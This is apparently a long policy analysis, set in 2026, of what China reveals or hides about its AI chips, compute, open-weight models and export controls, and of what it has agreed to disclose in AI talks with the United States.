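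Epoch AI doubts that Huawei's cheaper kind of memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the usual sense. In a photograph said to show the chip, the memory sits too far from the processor, and it has only half the bandwidth of the 910C's memory. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the slower memory that China can already make in quantity. If so, Huawei advertised its independence from foreign suppliers while obscuring that it had settled for slower memory to achieve it.

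### Stockpiles and foreign parts

Before American export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks from foreign suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that this was enough for one to two million Huawei chips and that it would run out in 2026. American officials can't seize the stockpile, but if they know its size, they can estimate how long China can keep making AI chips without new foreign memory.

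China might gain by exaggerating its stockpile of memory chips. Tighter controls would seem urgent to Washington if it believed the stockpile was nearly gone, but pointless for now if it believed China had enough for five years. This is an inference about China's interest, and a false claim would not last long, because China's output of AI chips would fall when the memory ran out.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how much each source of memory matters.

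| Memory used | Huawei chips, 2026 | Can Washington still cut it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory that China can make | 750,000 | Only through chipmaking machines |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled, or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | No |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | Only through chipmaking machines |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 | Yes |

Catching every memory smuggler in 2026 would have reduced Huawei's chip output by about 5%. Smugglers will matter more once the memory stockpile runs out. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The names of secret suppliers should therefore become more valuable to both sides.

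China can only partly hide its use of foreign parts, because anyone who obtains a chip can open it. Analysts who took apart an Ascend 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Taking a chip apart can show who made the parts, but not which intermediary bought them.

### Chips that got through and hardware rented abroad

Chinese labs can also import whole Nvidia chips or rent time on them in other countries. Some imports are legal, and Washington knows about those because it licenses them. American records show approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), although an approval does not prove that the chips arrived. Buyers have to conceal only the unlicensed imports.

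Exposure can cut off a suspected route for diverting chips long before investigators finish their work, as happened with Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. The US Commerce Department identified a possible diversion of chips and opened an investigation in 2024. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and American agents inspected a site in Singapore. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation and has not accused Nvidia of wrongdoing.

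Renting chips was safer than smuggling them because, until late 2026, American rules covered chip shipments better than remote use. The practitioners who spoke to Graylin and colleagues said that the chips Chinese labs use through partners abroad are mostly from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100. One of the report's contributors adds that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, allegedly used such chips in Southeast Asia. A lab that publicly confirmed such an arrangement would show Washington which contracts to stop.

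DeepSeek is a prominent example of a Chinese company that has said little about its chips. It gave no detailed account of the hardware it used to train V4 Pro, the larger version of its 2026 model, according to Agent Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026). That machine-written news digest is a weak source, but its report agrees with analysts' uncertainty over whether DeepSeek used Huawei chips, Nvidia chips or both. DeepSeek had been more open about V3, its December 2024 model, which it said it trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

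If DeepSeek had trained V4 entirely on Huawei chips, it would have had good reason to announce it, because the news would have pleased Beijing and helped to sell Huawei's hardware. We might infer from its silence that at least some of the hardware was foreign. DeepSeek's earlier difficulties also support this inference. When it tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

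The inference is not certain, however. DeepSeek might have used Huawei chips successfully but feared that saying so would bring new restrictions on Huawei's suppliers. It might also have wanted to keep its methods from competitors. At the Shanghai conference, several Chinese chipmakers labelled their machines as tested or "ready" for DeepSeek's models. These labels mean that the machines can run the models, which is much easier than training them. They do not show which chips DeepSeek used for training.

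### Locations, electricity and the national total

DeepSeek's new data centre is easier to find than its training records because, like other large data centres, it would be hard to hide from satellites. The same digest places the centre in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap electricity.

Analysts can estimate the compute inside a building from its electricity supply, but they also need to know whose chips it holds. Suppose, for illustration, that an Nvidia B300 needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and a Huawei Ascend 950 needs 1 kilowatt. A site that uses 100 megawatts could then run 50,000 B300s or 100,000 Ascend 950s. On paper, a B300 does 6.75 times as much computing as an Ascend 950, so the site would have more than three times as much compute with the Nvidia chips.

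China's industry ministry publishes figures for the country's total AI computing power, measured in operations per second. Readers can't tell from a total how much of that power comes from foreign chips or who can use it for a large training run. Beijing can therefore publish the total to show growth without helping American officials identify a supplier.

### How Washington has reacted

China's incentives are complicated because Washington may react to the same signal in different ways. If China looks strong, Washington could drop its export controls or tighten them. If China looks weak, American officials might be reassured, or they might decide that the controls work and should be tightened. Four episodes offer a rough test.

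| Chinese news | What Washington did afterwards | Evidence of a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei publishes its chip plans, September 2025 | Eased the review of some exports to China, January 2026 | Timing only |
| DeepSeek's founder tells investors of a compute shortage, May 2026 | Issued guidance on chips for Chinese companies abroad, 31 May | Very weak |
| Huawei shows the Atlas 950 and announces the Atlas 960, July to September 2026 | Restricted remote access to chips, November 2026 | Weak |
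| Suspected diversion of Nvidia chips comes to light | Investigated, then restricted remote access | Strong |

The January 2026 rule covered chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, an improved version of the H100. It fits the idea that strength persuades Washington to relax its controls, since there is less reason to withhold a chip from a country that will soon make a comparable one. But the timing doesn't prove that officials had Huawei in mind. The rule also let a Chinese company get better chips by giving up some secrecy about who used them. According to the Federal Register, an applicant has to list remote users in China and other restricted countries, and an independent laboratory has to test each shipment.

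We can learn little from the May guidance about how Washington responds to weakness. In it, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, reminded exporters that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate. That requirement was already more than a year old. Officials may not have heard of the founder's remarks by then, since he made them to investors the same month.

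Huawei's displays in 2026 did cause some alarm. In September, a week before Xi was due to meet President Trump in Washington, it announced the Atlas 960 and further chips for 2028 and 2029. George Chen, a consultant, told the Associated Press that the speed of the upgrade would "only heighten U.S. anxiety" (ABC News, *Huawei unveils new chip technologies*, 2026). Two months later Washington tightened its controls on foreign data centres, but that does nothing to stop Huawei from making chips.

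The November rule looks much more like a response to diversion. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule came amid global attention to diverted chips. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), linked it to the controversy around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

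The rule sets low limits. Without special approval, a data centre or group of linked centres can provide covered Chinese users with no more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 counts for about 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s. The rule gave data centres that already had such customers 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to apply for licences.

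This also makes it harder for Chinese labs to hide their computing power by staying silent. To obtain a licence, a data-centre owner in Malaysia has to tell American officials about its Chinese customers. Beijing can order a lab in Hangzhou to keep quiet, but it has much less control over a foreign company that rents computing power to the lab.

White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said at the end of November that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that advanced chips had reached China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026). A Chinese buyer who read his remark would have good reason to say nothing about where its chips came from. No comparable American statement ties new controls to a Chinese speech about chip speeds.

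Yet Washington does not always act on what it knows. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that China had exploited such loopholes "for years". American companies earn money from foreign data centres, and host governments want the investment, so officials had reasons to let Chinese labs keep renting chips abroad until a scandal made that difficult. Public knowledge of the renting did the labs little harm for a long time, but revealing the names of particular companies and sites was more dangerous.

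There is little sign that Washington worries less when China admits weakness. Graylin and colleagues write that American supporters of the controls treat Huawei's two-generation lag as proof that the policy is buying time. Opponents cite rented chips and clever engineering as proof that it is failing. In November a group of senators sent a letter asking for tighter controls, citing estimates that China's best AI was six to nine months behind. Each side can use news of Chinese weakness or strength to support the case it was already making. Beijing therefore has less to gain than the theory suggests from managing how others see its computing power, and a good deal to lose from exposing a supplier.

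### Who is speaking?

Many of these statements come from companies with their own reasons for making them. DeepSeek's founder needed to win over investors when he described the compute shortage. Cheung and Wang report that in the same remarks he said Chinese products were "rapidly dismantling" Nvidia's software advantage. Washington could take the shortage as proof that controls work and the software progress as proof that they will soon stop working.

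Huawei has a commercial reason to publish its chip plans. AI developers need months to adapt their software to its chips, and few will do so without knowing that better chips are coming. Huawei was also about to sell access to the Ascend 950 directly, starting in China on 30 September 2026 and in other countries two months later, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). These sales efforts explain its September announcements more simply than the Trump–Xi meeting does, especially as its annual conference was also in mid-September in 2025.

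At the 2026 event, Huawei brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 by nine months. It also said that supply could not keep up with demand, which Peddie (2026) calls a candid admission in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. Huawei may simply have been explaining to customers why they have to wait. The admission could also help Huawei at home, because the Chinese government works with SMIC and the chip designers to decide who gets scarce factory capacity, and a designer with a long queue of customers has a stronger claim to it.

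Chinese companies also differ in how much they could lose by antagonising Washington. According to Graylin and colleagues, Huawei regards its place on American sanctions lists as permanent. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against restrictions they consider unjustified. So Huawei has little reason to look harmless, while a company that still hopes for better treatment has more reason to avoid boasting about military-grade computing power or secret suppliers.

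Beijing's own preferences are harder to see and must be inferred, but state media have promoted Huawei's claims abroad. CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's international channel, carried Xu's claim that the new machines were the "most powerful" of their kind. A year later, People's Daily Online promoted the accelerated chip schedule to Japanese readers in *ファーウェイの新型AIチップ、前倒しリリースへ！ 性能2倍に* (2026). If the government thought publishing chip speeds endangered the country, it would probably have stopped Huawei from doing so, or at least not have advertised the speeds abroad.

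Looking strong may serve Beijing even if Washington keeps its controls. Reuters noted at the time of Xu's speech that China had told its companies not to buy Nvidia chips. Companies will accept such an order more easily if they believe Huawei's chips will soon be good enough. Looking strong also lets Chinese negotiators act as if China can do without American chips. The wish to reassure Chinese companies might explain why officials welcome publicity for Huawei whether or not it makes Americans more anxious.

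The state's message to foreigners is less consistent. *How the US uses chip curbs, investment screening, entity listings* (Hu and Liu, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quoted experts who called American chip restrictions "doomed to fail". Four days later, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), in the same newspaper, reported that tighter controls could partly limit access to computing power while speeding up the move to Chinese chips. Beijing meanwhile called the November rule "economic coercion", a complaint that makes more sense if the rule is harming China.

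Chinese AI developers gave Graylin and colleagues another reason to loosen US chip export controls. They argued that a lab short of compute has less to use on safety tests, so Washington should supply more chips if it cares about safety. This argument works only if the shortage is real and serious, whereas state media argue that the controls are failing. Both are arguments for looser controls, which suggests that Beijing and its companies want that outcome and will describe China as strong or weak depending on which seems more likely to achieve it.

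## Why does China publish its AI models, and where does the openness stop?

The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish the weights of their leading models, while American companies keep even their second-best models closed, as Webster points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). If the weaker side always had the most to hide, Chinese companies would guard their models more closely than American companies do.

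A company that publishes a model's weights gives rivals the model itself, whereas a government that publishes its warhead count gives them only information. Publishing weights still does China little harm. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang in July 2026 that most people lack the compute to run the largest Chinese models on a scale that could threaten China. The United States, the rival China worries about most, has the compute but already has stronger models. This explains why publishing is fairly safe, but not why a company would give away something so expensive to make.

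### Why give a model away?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights 11 days later. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had moved to OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed a company to publish such a capable model.

Moonshot's interest in publishing K3 is easier to understand. Webster notes that Chinese start-ups have too few chips to serve their users comfortably while training the next model. If a foreign bank runs K3 on its own servers, Moonshot doesn't have to find chips for that bank. Moonshot loses some revenue, but perhaps not much. K3 has more than two trillion parameters, which take up more than a terabyte at four bits each, too much for the memory of a dozen Nvidia H100 chips. Many customers can't afford that hardware and will pay Moonshot, or another company that has it, to run the model for them.

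Publication also helps with customers who don't trust a Chinese supplier. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, who directs its product strategy, said the company's leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek became famous for publishing R1 in January 2025. He added that Z.ai could not enter the American market without publishing its models, because "people just don't accept your API". Customers who use an API send requests to a model on the developer's computers, so the developer can see the requests and cut off the customer's access. Customers who have the weights can avoid both problems by running the model on their own computers.

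Outside developers then adapt the models at their own expense. By March 2026 they had made more than 100,000 versions of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Cheung and Wang see this as a way for China to make up in software for what it lacks in hardware. The number probably overstates how much these developers help, since someone who adapts Qwen for Portuguese contracts does little to improve Alibaba's next flagship model.

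Chinese chipmakers benefit too, because they can tune their hardware and software to a model once they have its weights. But DeepSeek could give Huawei the weights privately, so this is a reason to share them with chipmakers, not to publish them. Publishing does save the lab from negotiating separately with every small chip company.

Open weights also appeal to the government as a way to gain influence abroad. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body through which China promises to help developing countries with AI. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the standards that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules". Singapore's national AI programme has already built a model on Qwen. But open weights give China little leverage,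 because it can't take them back from a country that breaks its rules. Webster expects more modest gains, such as goodwill and extra business for Chinese cloud companies.

The US government would also find it hard to stop the spread of published weights. In January 2025 it announced a licensing requirement for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. It withdrew the rule two days before the requirement was due to take effect. Chinese legal scholars noticed the exemption for published weights, and Zhang and a co-author wrote that Chinese models could spread in a way American regulators would struggle to block.

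Domestic security is another reason for China to favour open models. A Chinese ministry that relied on a foreign closed model would send its data abroad, have no way to inspect the model and risk suddenly losing access. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in China and allow inspection, but the ministry would still depend on the company. With the weights, government offices, banks and the armed forces can run a model offline and train it further on classified data. They could do this without anyone publishing the weights abroad, however, so domestic security explains Beijing's interest in open models better than its tolerance of worldwide release.

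Some large Chinese companies keep some or all of their models closed. ByteDance hasn't published its Doubao models. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but sold Qwen 3 Max only through an API. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's technical team wanted to publish everything, while managers cared more about API revenue. Evidently Beijing encourages publication but doesn't require it. Companies with plenty of customers may also need the publicity less than Moonshot does.

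### What the weights show and what they leave out

Anyone with K3's weights can measure its performance, including on tests Moonshot would rather avoid. The files also show the model's architecture, including how many layers it has, how wide they are and how many groups of parameters it selects from when it processes a piece of text. Developers often add a technical report describing some of their methods.

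From these, outsiders can estimate how much compute the developer used for the final training run. For each token (a word or part of a word), a model needs about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct its errors. The total is therefore roughly

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

If a model uses 50 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, its final training run took about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Outsiders can get the parameter figure from the weights, but they need the developer to tell them the number of training tokens.

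The weights don't show how much compute the developer used on experiments. If it used four times as much on trials and failed runs as on the final training run, its total was 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and a rival who had only the weights would miss four-fifths of it. Knowing about the failures would also help a competitor avoid repeating them.

The published weights don't include the training data. Researchers can sometimes get a model to repeat passages it has memorised, but they can't reconstruct the whole dataset or how the developer cleaned it. The files don't identify the chips used for training, about which DeepSeek in particular has said little. They also reveal nothing about models the developer hasn't released.

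Publishing a model's weights therefore gives others a finished product but much less of the ability to make the next one. In that respect it is more like displaying a missile in a parade than publishing a map of missile silos, except that anyone can download the model and use it.

### The first signs of limits

Beijing was discussing limits on openness before Moonshot released K3. In May 2026 the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI, where Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control. Developers would only need to file a notice for basic technology. Frontier technology would require a security assessment and face export controls. Technology that bears directly on national security would in principle stay closed.

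Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help somebody make components of a biological or chemical weapon or find software vulnerabilities. Read literally, the rule on vulnerabilities would already rule out some Chinese releases, since GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits unaided.

The Ministry of Commerce then discussed the question with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies in June and early July, according to a Reuters report based on three unnamed people and carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Two of the people said the talks covered limits on the most advanced models, both open and closed. The talks also covered unreleased models. One person said officials talked about making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under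 the national security law, and about restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

Two of the sources said Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, had deeply worried Chinese authorities, who feared Washington might use it against China. In June, the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its most advanced models, though it later lifted the order for the general-purpose one. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US–China technology policy, told Shen (2026) of the *South China Morning Post* that China might make the same calculation as open models approached the abilities of Mythos.

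Yet Moonshot published K3's weights less than three weeks after the Reuters report. Webster infers that the government didn't consider the release an unacceptable risk, since it could have stopped it. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change that judgment, because a dissident with a powerful model would still have to reach people through platforms that the state watches closely. He thinks a growing cyber threat is a more plausible reason for a change. K3 was well behind the leading American models in cyber skills, so its release doesn't show how Beijing would treat a model that could do what Mythos does.

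Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai the day after K3's launch can be used to support either side. He called for open source and openness, then, in his next point, for security and control. Webster reads this as a tension Beijing had not yet resolved.

### The October draft

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls that would partly define where the openness stops. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48, 2026) proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine, to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its translation of the 2025 catalogue that other laws and regulations, not the catalogue itself, cover how officials review applications to export restricted technologies.

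The 23 AI entries cover models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The main proposals are these.

| Treatment | What it would apply to |
|---|---|
| Ban | Technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI |
| Ban | Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service |
| Ban | High-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work |
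| Licence | The largest or highest-ranked models, and models trained on "important data" |
| Licence | Advanced agents, and AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities |
| Licence | Design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, advanced packaging, and technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |
| Near-automatic licence | New open-source releases, data centres that Chinese companies own and run abroad, chip manufacture abroad, joint research using foreign resources, and work on international standards |
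| No control | API, app and web access, online software services, small models on users' devices, and technology already public through open-source release or academic papers |

"Core data" is the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and "important data" is the class below it. The ministries would ban or restrict models of any size trained on such data. This part of the draft comes closest to ordinary military secrecy, since a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data.

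Any other model needs a licence if its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations, if it has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public tests at the time of export. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) quotes the official annex entry by entry and confirms that the press reported these thresholds correctly.

The parameter test will probably catch more Chinese models than the compute test, because Chinese labs favour mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small share of their parameters at a time. If the model in the earlier illustration had two trillion parameters in total, it would reach the size limit with less than a tenth of 10²⁶ operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from 2025, used about a twenty-fifth of 10²⁶. The top-ten test catches smaller models that perform well, but only until newer models push them down the rankings.

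*China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan Ho-Him, Associated Press, 2026) identifies K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above the size limit, although the ministries named none. K3's weights would be exempt because they are already public. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (the magazine South Reviews, 2026) adds Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is closed and so would not be exempt. Under the draft, Baidu could still sell access to the model through an API, but would need permission to install it on a foreign customer's servers.

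The tests for agents are more detailed. One measures whether an agent can break a job into at least 20 steps, get the breakdown right 80% of the time and complete 90% of the subtasks. Others measure whether a system can run 60 agents together or choose correctly among 200 tools. An agent's success rate depends heavily on which tasks the examiner sets, so these figures are less precise than they look. A company that wants to avoid a licence will have good reason to choose hard tasks.

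The ban on malicious-code technology leaves a larger gap, because the ministry's public explanation doesn't make clear whether the ban covers general models. A general model that writes good software can often write an attack too. If officials applied the ban to every model that can do so, they would end open releases near the frontier. The near-automatic licences for open-source releases suggest that officials mean to ban only purpose-built tools.

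Those licences would still give officials a decision to make before a model is published. Until now a Chinese lab could publish a model unless somebody stopped it. Under the draft, uploading the weights of a listed model counts as an export, so the lab must apply before publishing, even if the answer comes almost at once. If officials later want to hold back a release, they will already have the lab's application. Reuters similarly wrote in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that excluding APIs could let companies keep expanding abroad while Beijing gained more oversight of sensitive transfers.

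The exclusion also suggests that Beijing is less worried about rivals copying Chinese models through an API than about losing whole companies and their technology. A foreign lab with API access can collect a model's answers and use them to train its own, yet officials left the API open. South Reviews traces the draft partly to Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta. In April 2026 Beijing ordered the parties to undo the sale, and Manus confirmed in August that it had ended the deal.

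One requirement that took effect at once is that companies must register before they export a listed technology, giving its purpose, expected value, destination and recipient. The recipient is hard to name for an open-source release, because anyone can download the files. On 23 October MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, wrote the same day that DeepSeek had also registered and gone ahead with its release.

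The rest was still a proposal at that point. Token Runner found no final catalogue on 28 October, and the ministries took comments until 15 November, so the final terms may differ from the draft.

### Distillation as a hidden supplier

Outsiders also cannot tell from published weights how much a Chinese model learned from American ones. A lab that distils a stronger model depends on continued access to its answers, much as a data centre depends on its chip supplier. China has reason to play down this dependence, because admitting it would show Washington what to cut off and make the models look less like a Chinese achievement.

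The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to a Reuters report published in November. That is a reasonable defence of the method, since American labs also train small models on the answers of large ones. But it doesn't address how much Chinese labs rely on other companies' models, a fact Washington could exploit.

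In the same Reuters report, an unnamed American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each view suits the people who hold it. If distillation is the main cause, American officials can restore the lead by blocking accounts, whereas Chinese developers would rather have credit for their own research. The second view seems more plausible, given the original research that Chinese labs have published, but nobody has quantified how much distillation contributed.

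The American crackdown of November 2026 may offer a partial test of how much distillation helped Chinese labs. If they lost access to American models and still stayed four to eight months behind, distillation could not have mattered very much. A widening gap would be harder to interpret, because Washington acted against smuggled and rented chips at the same time.

### Will the openness last?

On one reading, openness is a tactic of the side that is behind. A company with little fame, few chips and distrustful customers gives its model away because it couldn't sell it to many people anyway. Once it catches up, it can charge for access and has more to lose by publishing. Alibaba's managers were already reasoning this way in January.

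Some Chinese defenders of the October draft describe the state's interest similarly. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that China used to be mostly on the defensive against foreign technology blockades, but faces a new problem as it reaches the frontier in more fields. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan said the catalogue would stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. An unnamed solar executive praised the policy of opening mature technology while protecting the newest. China leads the world in solar panels, so it is not restricting those exports out of weakness.

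Chinese officials started drawing limits when the country's models came near the top, which is close to the reverse of what the weaker-side argument predicts. The timing fits better with the way China treats its missiles, hiding what a rival could use, since a rival may find more worth taking in a strong model than in a weak one.

The other reading is that China has reasons for openness that would remain after it caught up. If it were ahead, it would still want foreign countries to build on its technology, perhaps even more than it does now. The ministry's spokesperson promised easier exports for members of the new Shanghai organisation. Yuyuan Tantian also argued that open weights let researchers and governments without huge computing resources test models for danger, so that the leading labs don't make all the decisions about safety. That argument will stay useful to a government that wants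 a larger part in writing the world's AI rules.

The draft gives this reading some support, because officials who disliked openness on principle or out of habit would probably not have offered near-automatic licences for publishing the largest models. But officials can withdraw the easy licence later without changing the rest of the system, and they give up little by promising it while American models remain stronger.

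Both readings may be right, but for different models. The companies publish their best models mainly because they need attention and trust, and that need will probably fade before the state's wish for influence does. The state could still gain influence by publishing models that are good but not the best, since a hospital in Kenya, for example, doesn't need a model with the strongest hacking abilities. China will most likely keep publishing capable models but hold back the few that would be most useful to a rival or an attacker.

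China could stop publishing its best models because of danger or because of rivalry, and it would be hard to tell which. Either motive could explain a decision by Beijing to withhold a model with the cyber skills of Mythos, as Washington did. Withholding a model that led the general rankings but was poor at hacking would point more clearly to rivalry, because safety would be a weak excuse. The delay before publication is also worth watching. Moonshot published K3's weights after 11 days. If the weights of later flagships take six months, China will still be publishing its models, but only once they are no longer its best.

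## What has China offered to disclose in talks on AI?

Chinese companies give away whole models, but the Chinese government has promised to disclose very little in its AI talks with the United States. By November 2026 it had agreed in writing to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither government had publicly offered test results, figures for its computing power or details of unreleased models.

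### From Geneva to Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Afterwards they published separate summaries but no joint statement. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to export controls on chips, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Both complaints were familiar, so neither side can have learned much about the other's AI.

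The choice of delegates made a technical exchange less likely. The White House and the State Department led the American team, which included officials specialising in AI safety. The foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese team, with support from the science and industry ministries. Diplomats can explain a policy but are poorly placed to compare ways of testing a model.

Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024) reported that a Chinese summary of August 2024 talks between Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, and the American national security adviser pointed to a second round of government talks on AI. That round never took place under President Biden, but in November 2024 he and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to reveal how his country's nuclear command system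 works or whether it contains any AI.

Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, but gave no details of its scope. The White House had not formally announced it by then, though Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed the plan in interviews. Bessent wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. The Wire China relayed American press reports, which neither government had confirmed, that the summit agenda included unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons and misuse of open-source tools.

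### What the two governments wrote down in September

On 20 September 2026 Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent said it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI".

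Chinese writers on missiles had warned for years about strong countries that ask for transparency. Bessent's request, however, did not plainly favour the United States, because he asked for news of accidents rather than a count of chips, and a serious accident may well happen first to the country with the most advanced models. China had a different reason for caution. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the talks left out chip export controls, so China would not get easier access to chips in return.

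Beijing accepted within a week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the almost identical texts that the White House and the Chinese government published on 25 and 26 September. In both, the governments establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", schedule another exchange for November and promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Neither quoted passage defines an incident or requires anyone to report one.

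Even here the two versions differ on what to call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese text still called it AI. The name hardly matters, but the difference is a reason to be careful with any agreement that only one government describes.

The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists this separately from the AI channel. China might therefore explain a stray drone through a military officer on one line and a stray AI agent through a civilian official on another.

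### What one side said in November

Bessent expected the next exchange to go further. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his speech of 10 November, in which he said the two sides would probably share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release. That would give each country some technical knowledge it might not otherwise have. China's public summary did not mention testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

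Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is vaguer. It reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions, the incident channel or a separate session of the AI dialogue.

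Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's, but they could apply equally to a chatbot or a missile. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. Until Beijing confirms the understanding, we should treat it as an American account of what the leaders said.

Washington had issued its rule on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which didn't encourage openness either. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, had asked both governments in August to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao, 2026).

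### What would an incident report reveal?

The incident channel is the most concrete measure China has accepted, but the two governments have not settled its rules. Bessent spoke of either government quickly telling the other about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes found no public statement of how serious an incident must be to require an alert, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

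Xiao suggests it could cover major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, significant cyber events involving AI, large failures in critical infrastructure and newly found AI vulnerabilities. The list is broad. Unexpected behaviour is common in testing, so a government that reported every case would reveal a great deal to its rival about models still in development.

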